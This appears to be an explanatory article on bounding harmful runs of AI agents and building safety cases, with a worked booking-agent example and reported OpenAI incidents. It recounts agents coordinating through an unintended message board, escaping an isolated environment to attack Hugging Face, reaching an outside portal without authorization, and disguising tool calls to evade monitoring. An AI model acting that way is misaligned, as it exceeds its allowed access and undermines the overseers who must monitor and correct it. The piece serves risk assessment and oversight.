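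If the 700 agents had acted independently, the analyst would have 700 events and could estimate the rate to within about 7%. But the attack grew out of joint projects on the board, so the incident counts as one event when estimating how often a launch like this leads to an attack on an outside company. With one event, the 95% interval for the average number of attacks per launch of this size is about 0.03 to 5.6.

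The share of agents that took part is also hard to interpret. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 1.4% if it launched 50,000. Neither percentage measures what an agent would have done alone. Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 58% joined.

Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of escaping its sandbox, and if any copy escapes, 58% of the others follow. The chance of at least one harmful run is 63%, the same as if the copies acted independently. But the average number of harmful runs rises from one to about 37, so each copy's risk is about 37% instead of 1%. The 58% comes from a very different situation, so this is only an illustration, but testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the 37% risk.

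When copies can share findings, the analyst has to treat a whole batch of copies as one trial. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of batches cause harm takes 300 batches without harm, or 30,000 runs if each batch has 100 copies. Bouke proposes a cheaper first check, which compares copies that can share findings with copies that can't, giving both groups the same total budget. If sharing raises the rate of harm, the figure for isolated copies is too low for copies that share.

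### The number inside a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A bound on harmful runs is one piece of evidence in such an argument. The rest has to show that the bound's conditions hold, that the analyst has made some allowance for what the bound leaves out, and that somebody will withdraw the claim when the conditions change.

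AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover training but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

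The allowance for scenarios the model leaves out is the hardest number to justify. Testing whole runs reduces the problem, because reviewers count every harm they notice, including kinds nobody listed. The allowance then has to cover only what the tests could not produce, such as an attacker who appears after launch. If the bound comes from a list of scenarios instead, the allowance has to cover everything missing from the list.

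Past incidents offer a rough check on such a list. In seven of the 22 incidents that Bouke reviewed, several agents coordinated through an unintended channel. An analyst who had considered each agent separately would have missed all seven. If such incidents were as common in the analyst's own system as in Bouke's review, the modelled risk would have to be multiplied by 22/15, or about 1.5. The reviewed incidents aren't a random sample, so this factor is only a starting point. In 19 of the 22, an environment that was meant to be isolated had an open route to the internet, so a safety case that relies on isolation needs evidence that the environment is isolated.

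A safety case should state from the start which events void a claim and what happens when they occur. Before the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, agents were leaving each other messages on a shared server by 13 May. On 26 May some of them used a flaw in that server to reach the internet, and at around the same time an internal team noticed message-board activity and disallowed internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test that was using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack began on 11 July. Any bound that assumed isolated agents was therefore unsupported from 26 May at the latest, more than six weeks before the attack.

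OpenAI's new guidelines include rules of this kind. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, and OpenAI must have a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the safety case. Someone from another team also looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

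Fixed review dates are a poor substitute for reviews triggered by changes to the system. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. The second rule matters more for a numerical bound because models can change well within six months. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was due within about a month of its predecessor.

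### A good claim and a bad one

Suppose the travel company wants to put its booking agent into service. A claim with the necessary parts might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At up to 2,000 runs a month, the agent causes on average no more than 4.5 harmful runs a month |
| Harmful run | A run with any payment, booking or message that the traveller did not authorize |
| Conditions | One model version and one harness version; five named tools; one payment per booking; at most 40 tool calls, with the limit hidden from the agent; medium reasoning effort; no storage or accounts that copies share; requests like those of the previous month |
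| Evidence | 3,000 independent runs on different requests, with no harmful run found; reviewers caught 45 of 50 harmful runs that testers had planted |
| Bound under test conditions | 0.125% per run |
| Allowance for scenarios the tests could not produce | 0.1% per run, set by judgement |
| Events that void the claim | Any change to the conditions; any contact between copies; a harmful run of a kind the tests could not have produced; ten or more harmful runs in a month |

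The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 0.1%, on the share of harmful runs if reviewers notice every one. They caught 90% of the 50 planted ones, so the true share they catch could be as low as 80% at 95% confidence. Dividing 0.1% by 0.8 raises the bound to 0.125%. Each of the two results has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined bound has 90% confidence. Adding the allowance of 0.1% gives 0.225% per run, or 4.5 harmful runs in 2,000.

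Nearly half of the total is a judgement, which the 90% confidence doesn't cover. Listing it separately lets readers substitute their own estimate. Someone who thinks malicious hotel listings will mislead the agent in 1% of runs would get a total of 1.125%, or about 22 harmful runs a month.

A badly stated version might sound more reassuring, claiming that the agent is "99.9% safe per step" and that the company has seen "no serious incidents since launch". But if a step is a tool call and a run uses all 40 calls, a 0.1% risk per step comes to 3.9% per run, or 78 harmful runs a month, which is 17 times as many as the earlier claim allows. The claim about incidents can't be tested because it leaves out the number of runs, what counts as serious, and how hard anyone looked.

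In July, OpenAI made a statement much like that second half about its long-running model. It had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since it restored access. OpenAI didn't present this as a bound or give the number of runs. If there were 300 independent runs, the rate could still be 1%, and if there were 30,000, it would be below 0.01%, assuming OpenAI noticed every case. The statement also depends on what counts as "serious". When OpenAI replayed earlier failures with its new safeguards, one of the missed actions it judged low-severity was a command to kill every process the agent was allowed to kill, which timed out before it ran. An analyst who classed actions by what they would have done might have judged this one differently.

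### Testing a forecast against deployment records

Once the booking agent is in service, the company can check the claim against the number of harmful runs, provided it fixed the claim and the definition of harm beforehand. If harmful runs average 4.5 a month and runs are independent, the chance of ten or more in a month is 1.7%, so such a month would be good evidence that the claim is wrong.

A month with fewer than ten harmful runs is weak evidence that the claim is right. If the true rate were twice the claimed limit, 59% of months would still have fewer than ten. If copies tend to fail together, ten harmful runs in a month may share one cause, so the company should also count separate causes.

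Blocked attempts give an earlier signal because they are more common. Suppose 60 of the 3,000 test runs contained one. The forecast for a month of 2,000 runs is then 40, and with chance variation in both the test and the month, the count should fall between about 24 and 56. If the first month brings 80, the company can conclude, even if no harm has occurred, that the agent, its tasks or its environment differs from the test.

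Months of service with no known harmful runs can also replace part of the judgement in the claim. After 6,000 runs in service with no harmful run found, and with 80% of harmful runs being detected, the bound is 0.0625% per run. This figure comes from real travellers and websites, so it needs no allowance for ordinary differences between test and deployment. But it is weak evidence about attackers who haven't yet tried anything.

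Harm is often discovered late. In one incident that Bouke lists, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected the incident on 11 August, 54 days later, and disclosed it on 24 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a broad review of past activity has led OpenAI to inform more than 100 organizations about unauthorized actions by its agents. An evaluator who checked a forecast against the records available in July would have counted far too few events.

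If only 60% of harmful runs are discovered within a month, the travel company should expect to have found 2.7 by then instead of 4.5, and the alarm should go off at seven cases instead of ten. The company can estimate the 60% from how long earlier cases took to discover, and it should repeat each month's comparison a few months later.

The records also have to be accurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated from the Hugging Face incident, agents had disguised some of their tool calls, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI has told the two organizations that it has fixed all the flaws affecting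 its production safeguards, but they have not verified the fixes. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage for transcripts, such as storage that accepts each record once and never lets anyone change it. For the booking agent, the seller's list of payments received is an independent check, because the agent can't edit it.

A count of events can also stay level while the events get worse. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents hardly changed, but OpenAI found that the more significant kind, such as passing on data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. A company that compared only the total with its forecast would have missed this increase.
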